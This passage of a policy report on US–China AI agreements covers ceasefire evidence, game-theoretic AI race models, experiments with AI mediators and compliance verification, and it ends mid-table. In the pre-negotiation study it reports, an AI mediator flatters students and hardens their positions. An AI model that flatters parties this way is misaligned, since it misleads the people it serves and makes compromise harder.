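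North Korea, one of Beardsley's main examples, shows how uncertain that inference can be. In 1994 Jimmy Carter, by then a private citizen, went to Pyongyang during a crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme. His visit led to an agreement under which North Korea froze its plutonium reactor in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. It later pursued uranium enrichment in secret, the agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Beardsley treats the talks as a way for North Korea to gain time. But the plutonium freeze held for about eight years and the promised reactors fell far behind schedule, so North Korea may have meant to comply at first and later changed its mind.

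An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it covered only the largest data centres. A government could open those to inspectors while it developed advanced AI elsewhere by another route, such as many smaller training runs.

The weeks after a signing are also risky. Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements*, studied 50 ceasefires signed between 1989 and 2008. Many took effect some time after the signing, and in 31% of those that the parties eventually violated, fighting occurred before the ceasefire took effect. Park suggests that armed groups may use the gap to improve their positions. A limit on AI training that took effect six months after signature would give both countries a reason to start their largest runs immediately.

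### A limit that outlives its first year

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that no training run may use more than 100 units of computing, because a system that both consider too dangerous would need 300. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to get the same result. If they cut it to a quarter within a year, a developer could build that system with 75 units without breaking the agreement. The table compares a fixed limit with one that falls by about 29% every three months.

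| Months after signing | Computing needed for the forbidden system | Fixed limit | Scheduled limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 212 | 100 | 71 |
| 6 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 9 | 106 | 100 | 35 |
| 12 | 75 | 100 | 25 |

The fixed limit becomes useless in the tenth month, even though nobody has cheated. The scheduled limit keeps its margin as long as the forecast is right. If algorithms improved twice as fast, halving the requirement every three months, the scheduled limit would also fail in the tenth month.

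A permanent technical body could reduce this danger by regularly measuring how much computing a set of reference tasks requires and adjusting the limit by a formula. But it would see only the algorithms developers showed it. A government that wanted a looser limit would keep its best methods secret, so the limit would need a wide margin from the start.

Park's results are a reason not to leave such adjustments to future negotiations. Park counted five features that make a ceasefire flexible, including amendment clauses, plans for further talks and the lack of a statement that the agreement is binding. Each additional feature raised the risk of a violation by 32%, or by 46% when Park counted from the day the ceasefire took effect. If the terms are open, each side has a reason to hold back on its obligations or to fight for a better position before the next round of talks.

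The effect may be partly spurious, because groups that sign half-heartedly may also prefer flexible terms. Park also expects flexibility to do less harm between states that deal with each other repeatedly. A group that has disarmed in a civil war may not survive a single betrayal, whereas the United States and China would probably both survive one and be able to respond. Another study in Kane's review, by Ramzi Badran, counts renegotiation procedures among the features of a well-designed agreement, but Badran combined 18 features into one index, so the result does not show whether renegotiation helped.

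A formula set when the agreement is signed would avoid much of the trouble that Park describes, because neither side could improve its terms by manoeuvring before a review. The default after a deadlocked review also matters. If the limit lapses, a government that wants to race can get its way by refusing to agree. If the old limit stays in force, that government only has to wait until better algorithms make the limit ineffective. But if the limit keeps falling unless both governments decide otherwise, the one that wants a looser limit has to bargain for it.

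Scheduled cuts would reduce the advantage of the country with more chips, because each cut would leave more chips idle and make good algorithms more valuable. If that country expected this to continue, it might refuse to sign, or leave once the cuts began to hurt. The agreement might have to offer it compensation that also lasts.

Payments from a mediator would be a poor way to make an agreement last. In the earlier example of a training limit, the leading state gets 0.5 by complying and 0.7 by cheating. A mediator could keep it complying by paying it 0.25 a year, but the state would cheat as soon as the payments stopped. Fast detection would also keep it complying, and wouldn't require anyone to keep paying.

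Trade between the two countries could be more durable than outside aid, provided neither side has to give up something permanent for something the other can take back. At Camp David, Israel agreed to return the Sinai, which it could not have recovered without another war, in exchange for diplomatic recognition, which Egypt could withdraw at any time. Beijing would face a similar imbalance if it disclosed its training methods in return for American chips, because Washington could later stop the chip sales and would still know the methods. Exchanging a pause in training for a supply of chips would be more even, because each government could end its part if the other broke the deal.

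## Would knowing more about each other's progress make an AI race safer?

An information broker would replace some of each government's guesses about the other's AI programme with facts. Those facts would reduce danger only if they made the governments more careful. A government that learns its rival is years behind can slow down without losing its lead, but if the rival is only a month behind, it may skip safety tests to stay ahead. Researchers have modelled both reactions and disagree about which is stronger.

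### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins every team.

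A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all teams' capabilities. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

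| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Governments already know something about their own laboratories, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, so the middle column is the natural starting point. A broker that disclosed capabilities would move the two governments to the last column, raising the risk in the first case and lowering it in the second.

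Disclosure is dangerous when the teams turn out to be close. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win with any level below 0.2, and would take that gamble because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, so that the laggard cannot overtake it even by abandoning safety altogether, and the risk of disaster is 70%. With a known lead of 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

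When capabilities are secret, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. As µ rises, races between two weak teams become rare faster than close races do, so secrecy is safer in the first case. In the second case, a team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above one third, but a team that knows it leads by 0.25 can choose one half.

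A broker could not avoid the problem by reporting only large gaps, because each government would take the broker's silence to mean that the race was close.

### How much a small lead is worth

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. Its "decisiveness" measures how reliably the state with the better performance (capability minus safety) wins. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 73% of the time if decisiveness is 2, and 99% if it is 10. *Racing to the Precipice* describes the extreme case, in which any lead guarantees victory.

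Solving their equations for an enmity of 0.9 gives these risks of disaster when both states know each other's capability:

| Leader's advantage in capability | Decisiveness 2 | Decisiveness 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 9% |

News that the rivals are even is therefore alarming only if a small lead would decide the race. In their main example, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a lead equal to a third of the capability range wins 95% of the time.

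Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily to build one first. Their model thus implies that openness is safer early in a race and secrecy is safer near the end. Their paper cited surveys in which experts thought human-level AI was decades away. If governments now believe that a decisive system is close, and that more computing power will reliably produce it, the same model implies that disclosing capabilities would make the race less safe.

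Their historical cases support the model only loosely. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States hurried to build its own missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented the initial rush, but most of the build-up came after that discovery, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles.

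The Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb but kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war. Learning that a rival is behind may do little to slow a programme that already has money and momentum.

### When the laggard gambles

In the models so far, each state makes a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over multiple periods, in which the laggard may catch up. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful system it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait and learn more. Either state can cause a disaster, and both would rather lose the race than suffer one.

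In this model, a level race can be safer than an unequal one. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a reasonable chance of working, the laggard deploys it immediately because waiting would probably mean losing. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a system it understood better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and a level race is more dangerous.

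Stafford and colleagues assume that both states always know who is ahead, so they do not compare openness with secrecy. But their result suggests that news of a large gap may not always be calming. A hostile laggard that learned it was further behind than it had thought might gamble if it could still win.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from 2026, offers some evidence that people behave this way. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour also contributed. However, participants who chose unsafe development put only themselves at risk, whereas the three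 models assume a shared disaster.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Stafford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How decisive is a lead? | The better performer always wins | Anywhere from almost irrelevant to certain victory | The more powerful system gets the first chance to win, but may fail |
| How does closeness affect danger? | A known close race is the most dangerous | A known close race is very dangerous if leads are decisive | A close race can be safer than one with a capable, hostile laggard |
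| Who can cause an accident? | The winner | The winner, or either state in an extension | Either state |
| Who bears it? | Every team equally | Every state equally | Both states equally |

All three treat each country as a single racer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. American and Chinese companies might therefore keep racing their domestic competitors even after reassuring news about the other country's progress.

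### Information that lets both sides slow down

If two states can respond to each other, each can also use information about the other's progress to slow down only if the other does. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep developing a technology until each decides to stop for good. Further progress risks a disaster that ruins both. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the model may also apply to the United States and China.

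If news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival carries on unaware. Both firms may then race forever because neither gains by stopping first. Fast news prevents this when each firm is confident that the other is rational. But if each suspects that the other will never stop, somewhat faster news can make matters worse.

In one of their examples, a continuing race leads to disaster after one year on average, and each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop on the same day, although they may also race. With a delay between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster, because news arrives fast enough that each prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped, but too slowly for either to risk stopping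 first. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. The dangerous middle range disappears once each firm sees more than about a 12% chance that the other would stop, so it may matter little in practice.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a different delay, the one between building a model internally and releasing it. In the paper, firms can change speed at any time, and danger arises when they get ahead of safety research. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before its rival can react.

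Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's income by about 15% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Suppose also that safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm, and that both firms discount future income by 10% a year. If getting ahead of safety research brings a 3% annual risk of disaster, the paper's formulas imply that both firms will keep to a safe pace only if internal progress becomes public within about 16 months. At a 4% risk, they could tolerate a delay of more than four years. Below 2.5%, even immediate disclosure would not be enough.

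Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a role for outside evaluators who track models inside a company before release. In *Racing to the Precipice*, disclosing the same facts could increase danger because the teams had no chance to slow down together. So the case for a broker is much stronger when disclosure comes with an agreement on limits.

The size of the capability gap between rivals may also determine whether an agreement is possible. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact can work only if the gap is of certain sizes, so negotiators would need to know roughly how large it is.

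### When news of a lead invites an attack

Accurate information about a rival's progress can also lead a government to strike before the rival becomes too strong. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even when both sides are fully informed, because the rising state cannot bind itself to keep offering generous terms once it is stronger. This is known as the commitment problem.

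Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year for ten years. One of them receives 0.6 a year, so peace is worth 6 to it. If it attacked now, it would have a 60% chance of taking everything and would lose 0.5 in the fighting, so an attack is worth 5.5. Then its rival makes a breakthrough that will cut the state's share to 0.3 from next year. The rival could offer it everything this year to prevent an attack, but peace would still be worth only 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the state attacks.

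If the rival hides the breakthrough, it makes no such offer, and peace is worth 0.6 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.3, to the other state. A state that cannot tell whether there has been a breakthrough has to weigh that 3.3 against the 6 it would get from peace if there were none. It attacks on suspicion alone if it puts the chance of a breakthrough above about 19%.

| Chance of a breakthrough | Attacks without a broker | Attacks with an accurate broker |
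|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | In 10% of cases |
| 30% | Always | In 30% of cases |

The broker causes attacks when suspicion is low and prevents them when it is high. Timing matters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe found that a state's estimated time to completing a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of its programme does. A report that a rival was three months from a decisive AI system would be more provocative than a report that it was working on one.

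Openly attacking a nuclear power would harm the attacker by far more than 0.5 on this scale. Washington or Beijing would be more likely to turn to sabotage or tighter trade controls, which would do them less harm and so require less provocation. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to sustain cooperation by threatening a rival's data centres, but such a threat needs reliable information to work. If both governments knew from the start that a broker would report a forbidden breakthrough, they might not attempt one. Suddenly exposing a breakthrough already under way, however, would invite the threatened attack.

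The declining state's fear also depends on what its rival would do with a lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signalling games by Fearon and Powell to this problem. One state knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate the other's sovereignty, and the other has to guess. A broker might find no plans for aggression in the leading state's files, but that state could make such plans after it had won. A signal of restraint would be more convincing if exploiting the lead would then harm the leader, for example because the other state controlled something the leader needed.

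### Which facts to disclose

Reports on safety effort look more promising than reports on capability. In the level race with a decisiveness of 10, each state chooses a safety level of only 0.22 when both choose at the same time, as Emery-Xu and colleagues assume. If one state could first commit to 0.6 and prove it, the other's best reply would be 0.48, because it could take more care and still probably win. The risk of disaster would fall from 78% to 49%. Even the state that committed first would be better off, although it would win only 24% of the time.

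Sharing safety methods can make a race more dangerous. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. Both states hold back if deploying their most powerful systems would carry a 21% risk of disaster. If a shared discovery cut this to 16%, both would deploy, and the paper's equations imply that the overall risk would rise from about 4% to 17%.

Researchers also disagree about how news of accidents would affect a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that smaller disasters will not slow a race in which the winner still takes everything. But its model assumes a fixed pace of safety research, so an accident cannot lead anyone to do more of it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state's choice between racing and pausing depends partly on the expected harm from losing control of superintelligence. An accident that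 raised both governments' estimates of that harm could push them towards a pause. It could also reveal that one of them had a more advanced system than its rival had believed.

| Kind of information | When disclosure calms a race | When disclosure inflames it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The gap is large and the laggard cannot win by gambling, or both sides have agreed to slow down together | The race is close and a small lead would decide it, or an unexpected breakthrough gives the rival a reason to attack |
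| Safety effort | One side proves that it is more careful than the other assumed | One side turns out to be cutting corners |
| Compliance | Reports confirm restraint, or reveal a breach while the other side can still respond | A report reveals a breach after the cheating side has gained a dangerous lead |
| Intentions | A state makes it costly for itself to exploit a lead | Evidence shows that a state plans to use a lead against its rival |
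| Accidents | Both sides learn that the technology is more dangerous than they thought | The accident reveals an unexpectedly advanced system |

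## What have AI mediators been shown to do?

Most experiments on AI mediation concern small disputes between private people, such as a quarrel over a refund. AI systems have drafted statements that groups liked and have calmed angry participants, but researchers have not yet shown that AI mediation makes disputes more likely to end in agreement. None of these experiments involved governments, and there appears to be no public record of an AI system mediating between states. Diplomats do have AI tools, but these help one side prepare.

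### Wording that a group can accept

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements of common ground. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how the system works. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate statements of what the group has in common. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. The members see the leading drafts, rank them and criticise the winner in writing, and the system then produces a revised set. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The simulated election did more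 than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed.

An earlier version added up scores instead of counting rankings, which would have let people gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose two people score statement A at 6 and statement B at 5, while a third scores A at 4 and B at 5. A wins by 16 points to 15, but the third person can make B win by scoring A at 0. With rankings, A wins by two votes to one in either case. But if the only voters are two governments, and Washington prefers one draft while Beijing prefers another, the vote is a tie. The method could then only discard drafts that both governments liked less than some alternative.

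More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). That is a modest lead over an even split, and the human mediators were amateurs, each picked at random from a six-person group, according to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*. Groups were also less divided after using the machine. Tessler and colleagues report similar results from a sample that matched the UK population, but no outside team appears to have published a replication.

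Critics have questioned what participants' preference for the machine's statements means. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, suggest that participants may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, without understanding how much its results depended on choices such as the ranking method. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a system that optimises for agreement removes the friction through which people learn what others value.

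Governments may not mind losing that friction, but they have a related problem, which is that vague text is often the easiest to endorse. A system that maximised endorsement could produce text as vague as the neutral states' test-ban memorandum of 1962.

### Calming a quarrel over a refund

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested an AI mediator during a simulated dispute. Each of 164 people played an online seller whose buyer claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, the seller had refused, and each had posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played every buyer. Sellers had either no mediator, a human mediator, or an AI mediator that used two versions of the newer GPT-5.

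| | No mediator | Human mediator | AI mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 59 | 50 | 55 |
| Ended in agreement | 27 (46%) | 21 (42%) | 29 (53%) |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | – | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Share of opportunities the mediator used to suggest a trade-off | – | 7% | 38% |

The AI mediator's higher agreement rate could easily be due to chance. It is 7 percentage points above the rate without a mediator, but the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from 11 points lower to 25 points higher. An experiment would need about 800 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points.

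The clearest result is that sellers' messages showed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI mediator stepped in. Another AI model scored these emotions, and the combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 before the mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. The score did not fall significantly with human mediators, or in unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in.

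But the scoring was unreliable. When people rated a sample of the same messages, their ratings correlated moderately with the model's for anger (0.58) but barely for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The result is therefore most believable for anger, but for anger alone the difference between the three conditions fell just short of statistical significance.

Hale and Gratch also measured joint gains, which arise when each side gives up what matters less to it. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among four issues. On average, sellers put 39 points on refusing the refund and 30 on getting the buyer's review removed. The AI buyer put 57 on the refund and 14 on keeping its review up. If the seller pays the refund and the buyer removes the review, they gain a combined 87 points on these issues, compared with 53 if neither gives way.

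The AI mediator's advantage over human mediators in total points was larger when the two sides' priorities differed more, but this trend was marginally significant (*p* = 0.056). Some of this trend may come from fewer walkouts rather than better deals, because both sides scored zero when they failed to agree. The comparison also excluded unmediated disputes, so it does not show that the AI mediator improved on direct talks.

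Outperforming these human mediators was a small achievement, because they were crowd workers with a short list of instructions, and their disputes ended in agreement slightly less often than disputes with no mediator. Calming the parties would also matter less in talks on computing limits, where officials mostly exchange prepared texts, than in a sudden crisis.

### Preparing each side in private

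Mediators often meet each party alone before the talks begin. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built an AI system for these meetings and compared it with professional mediators. Their 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, noise and guests. In conversations of 8 to 10 minutes, 20 students talked with the AI system and the other 18 with a professional. None of the students then negotiated, so the main results are their own ratings before and after the conversation.

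On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose by about 0.65 in both groups. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by 0.80 with the AI system and 0.73 with the professionals. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a sizeable difference between the AI system and the professionals. The AI system inferred the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

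But the AI system flattered the students, with about 37% of its messages containing affirmation, compared with 19% of the professionals'. Students who had talked with it then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked with a professional rated them as less important. Bergen and Kraus interpret the increase as a sign that the students were becoming more committed to their positions.

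Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers, and had a second model check each message more strictly before the student saw it. Affirmation fell to 17% among 22 new students, but the rise in trust was no longer statistically significant. Bergen and Kraus do not report whether these students also became more flexible.

This kind of flattery could damage talks on AI. A system that met American and Chinese officials separately and told each delegation that its demands were reasonable would make both less willing to compromise. The officials might still prefer it to a mediator that challenged their demands.

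### What the participants never had to do

The sellers in the refund experiment could earn at most $3 extra, and no one in these experiments negotiated against a trained opponent. Participants also had little opportunity to deceive the mediator. Hale and Gratch showed both kinds of mediator each side's stated priorities and based the sellers' bonus on the same priorities, so sellers could not report one set of priorities to the mediator and be paid according to another.

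A government could lie to an AI mediator. In the experiment by Casella and colleagues, players could lie to the computer mediator, but it followed a fixed rule and could not question them. A language model could ask follow-up questions and compare answers given weeks apart, but nobody appears to have tested whether this would expose a bluff by a professional diplomat.

Compliance is also untested. The refund dispute ended as soon as one side accepted the other's proposal, so a seller could not promise a refund and then keep the money. Researchers could test compliance by letting sellers decide a month later whether to pay. Even a month would be short, since Beardsley found that the benefits of human mediation take years to fade.

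### Models mediating between models

Simulations cost less than experiments with people, and researchers can choose how many parties take part and how hostile they are. *ProMediate* (2025), for example, varies the difficulty of simulated group negotiations by making the parties more accommodating or more competitive.

In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 1,661 conversations in which characters from different countries clash over cultural values. In one, a man from Cyprus and a woman from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbour. Two legal simulations are based on real disputes: Wei, Li and colleagues' *ProMediConv* (2026) and Chen, Li and colleagues' *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025).

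| | Source of the disputes | Who plays the parties | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Invented scenarios based on a survey of values in many countries | AI models | Checked the conversations and the scoring |
| Wei and colleagues | 972 cases from published books on mediation | AI models | Labelled the parties' attitudes, for comparison with models' labels |
| Chen and colleagues | 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court | AI models | Compared simulated mediations with human ones |

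Lee and colleagues asked six models to pick when a mediator should step into a ten-turn conversation. The models chose correctly between 11% and 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may do much better.

After further training on similar conversations, three open models chose the correct moment more than 91% of the time. The researchers defined that moment as the turn at which they had instructed the simulated characters to start disagreeing. The trained models may have learned to recognise how that particular software simulates the start of an argument, which would be of little use with real people.

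Chen and colleagues ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations and had legal experts compare some of them with human versions of the same 20 disputes. On most of the 18 points of comparison, the experts usually saw no difference, but when they saw one, it often favoured the simulation. They judged that the simulated parties communicated more effectively in 50% of the disputes and the human parties in 5%. The simulated parties were also better at avoiding offensive language.

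A mediator that succeeds with unusually polite and articulate simulated parties may fail with real ones. Simulations of talks between states would be even harder to trust. Legal experts can recognise a realistic quarrel between neighbours, but few people have seen American and Chinese officials bargain in private over AI, so few could judge whether a simulation of those talks was realistic.

### Helping diplomats prepare

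The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think-tank, has built one of the most advanced AI tools for peace negotiations. Work on its Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator began under the Biden administration, with guidance from National Security Council officials. According to The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals*, CSIS first had 45 experts play a tabletop game simulating negotiations between Russia, Ukraine and their allies. It then gave an AI model the data from the game, a database of 374 peace agreements and ceasefires, analyses of media coverage and specialists' answers to a questionnaire about possible trade-offs.

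The public version, released in February 2025, lets a user build a draft agreement from 20 items on territory, security, economics and justice. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* describes how the simulator evaluates the draft. For Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, each item has one score from 0 to 10 for how well it satisfies that party and another for how willing the party would be to compromise on it. The simulator warns the user if the draft leaves any party below the level at which that party would probably abandon the talks, and can suggest items that might improve the draft.

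These scores come from a survey of policy specialists and people close to the negotiations. The simulator can quickly find combinations that a tired negotiator might miss, but its only information about Moscow's private limits is what those experts believe. CSIS gave the full model to Ukrainian, American and European negotiators but not to Russian ones, so it was a planning aid for one side of the war. There is no public record of whether the negotiators used it.

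CSIS does not appear to have published a test of the simulator's accuracy either, though some of its published results show why one is needed. For *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* (2025), researchers gave a language model 333 peace agreements and 79 news articles and asked it for three possible settlements to the war in Ukraine. The most modest had Russia withdraw its forces without receiving much in return. The most ambitious included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia. The researchers warned that language models cannot produce reliable insights without proper benchmarks and up-to-date data.

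A later study, CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* (2025), compared an AI model with experts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played national leaders and answered each survey question 1,000 times. The model and the experts both predicted that Ukraine would not join NATO for now, but the model rated Russia as much less flexible about Ukrainian rearmament than the experts did. Averaging 1,000 answers reduces random variation but would not correct a consistent mistake about what Russia wants.

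A month later, CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* (2025) reported that an AI version of the survey found more room for bargaining over NATO than the experts had. Agreement with experts is a weak test because the experts may be wrong and the model was trained on much of the same commentary. CSIS could learn more by recording the model's predictions before each round of talks and comparing them with the terms each government then accepted or rejected.

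Russia also uses AI to prepare for negotiations. Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of President Vladimir Putin, told a Moscow conference in November 2026 that an AI model could draft a diplomatic agreement and then suggest how to make it better reflect the Russian position, according to APN's *Artificial intelligence helps formulate the Russian position in diplomatic negotiations* (2026, in Russian). 24 Kanal's *Putin's negotiator Dmitriev says he consults AI on a peace deal* (2026, in Ukrainian) links the remark to drafts of a settlement with Ukraine, although he does not mention one in the words it quotes. It adds that Dmitriev did not say which models he used.

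The United Nations has come closer to using AI in mediation itself. In Libya and Yemen, it used language software to analyse the political views it asked the public to share online, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024). This helped mediators listen to more people, but humans still ran the talks.

### When each side negotiates through an agent

If both governments already prepare with AI, they could also let AI agents negotiate routine details for them. *Habermolt* (2026) gives a practical reason to delegate. An AI mediator can process hundreds of opinions quickly, but participants still have to read its drafts and reply, which limits the pace. Governments have a similar bottleneck, since several ministries may need to approve each change to a text.

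*Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared three kinds of AI help in negotiations among several people. Researchers randomly assigned groups to have access to an AI adviser, an AI coach, an AI delegate that could negotiate for its user, or no AI. Groups with delegates achieved an average result of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for groups without AI, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. Advisers and coaches made almost no difference.

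Delegation would also give a mediator the new task of influencing which agents the parties choose before the talks start. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a game. In one example, two parties each decide whether their agent will communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format, and they have opposite preferences. If they choose the same format, the party that prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they choose different formats, the agents misunderstand each other and each party loses 2.

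A mediator could toss a coin and recommend the result to both parties. Each would then get 4 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation, because it would lose 2 if their choices didn't match. A mediator with money could instead promise a bonus worth 8 to any party that chose ordinary language when the other did not. Ordinary language would then be each party's best choice whatever the other did, so both would choose it and the mediator would never have to pay the bonus.

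Another example is closer to an arms race. The parties' agents bargain over a contract, and each party chooses between an expensive, powerful model and a cheap one. The second party can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the bargaining more efficient but shifts the outcome in that party's favour.

| | First party | Second party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice: both use cheap models, and the second adds the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
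| Mediator forbids the tool: both use cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Both use expensive models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

Both parties would be better off with expensive models and no tool than when they choose freely, but neither has a reason to buy the expensive model. If the mediator forbids the tool, the total payoff rises, but the second party's falls by 0.05. A company that runs an online marketplace could impose such a ban on its users, but a mediator between states could not, because the second state would be free to refuse.

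The first party could win the second party's consent by handing over 0.1 of its gain, which would leave them with 4.52 and 3.95. Even then, the second party would do better to accept the transfer and secretly keep using the tool. Washington and Beijing would have the same problem with any promise about which AI systems their negotiators use, since neither could see what the other was running.

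## Could an AI broker check compliance without exposing secrets?

A government that had signed a limit on AI training could prove it was complying by opening its data centres to the other side's inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments seldom offer this kind of proof. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating often also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. An agreement therefore works only if the inspecting side can see enough to catch cheating without learning so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. If no level of access allows this, the two states will not reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

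### Proof that gives too much away

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it was protecting information about Saddam Hussein's security. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded him, and he lived in palaces large enough to hold weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

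Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could easily see them. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could switch quickly to making military planes, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on them. Britain did not want inspectors to find out how low its military stocks had fallen, a shortage one of its ministers called the "bareness of the cupboard".

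The same data-centre chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, so counting them from outside gives little evidence of compliance. Inspectors could tell how the chips were used from the logs and code, but these also contain the owner's best methods.

The earlier example of a training limit illustrates both requirements. The leading state gets 0.5 if it keeps the limit, 0.7 if it cheats unnoticed and 0.45 if the other side catches it quickly, so it will keep the limit only if its chance of being caught is at least 80%. The trailing state gets 0.5 under the limit and 0.3 from racing. Suppose that human inspectors pick up useful methods, and that each 10 percentage points of detection adds 0.03 to the trailing state's payoff from racing. A broker that leaked a third as much would add 0.01 for the same gain in detection.

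| Chance of catching a secret run | Leading state's payoff from cheating | Trailing state's payoff from racing, after human inspections | Trailing state's payoff from racing, with a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
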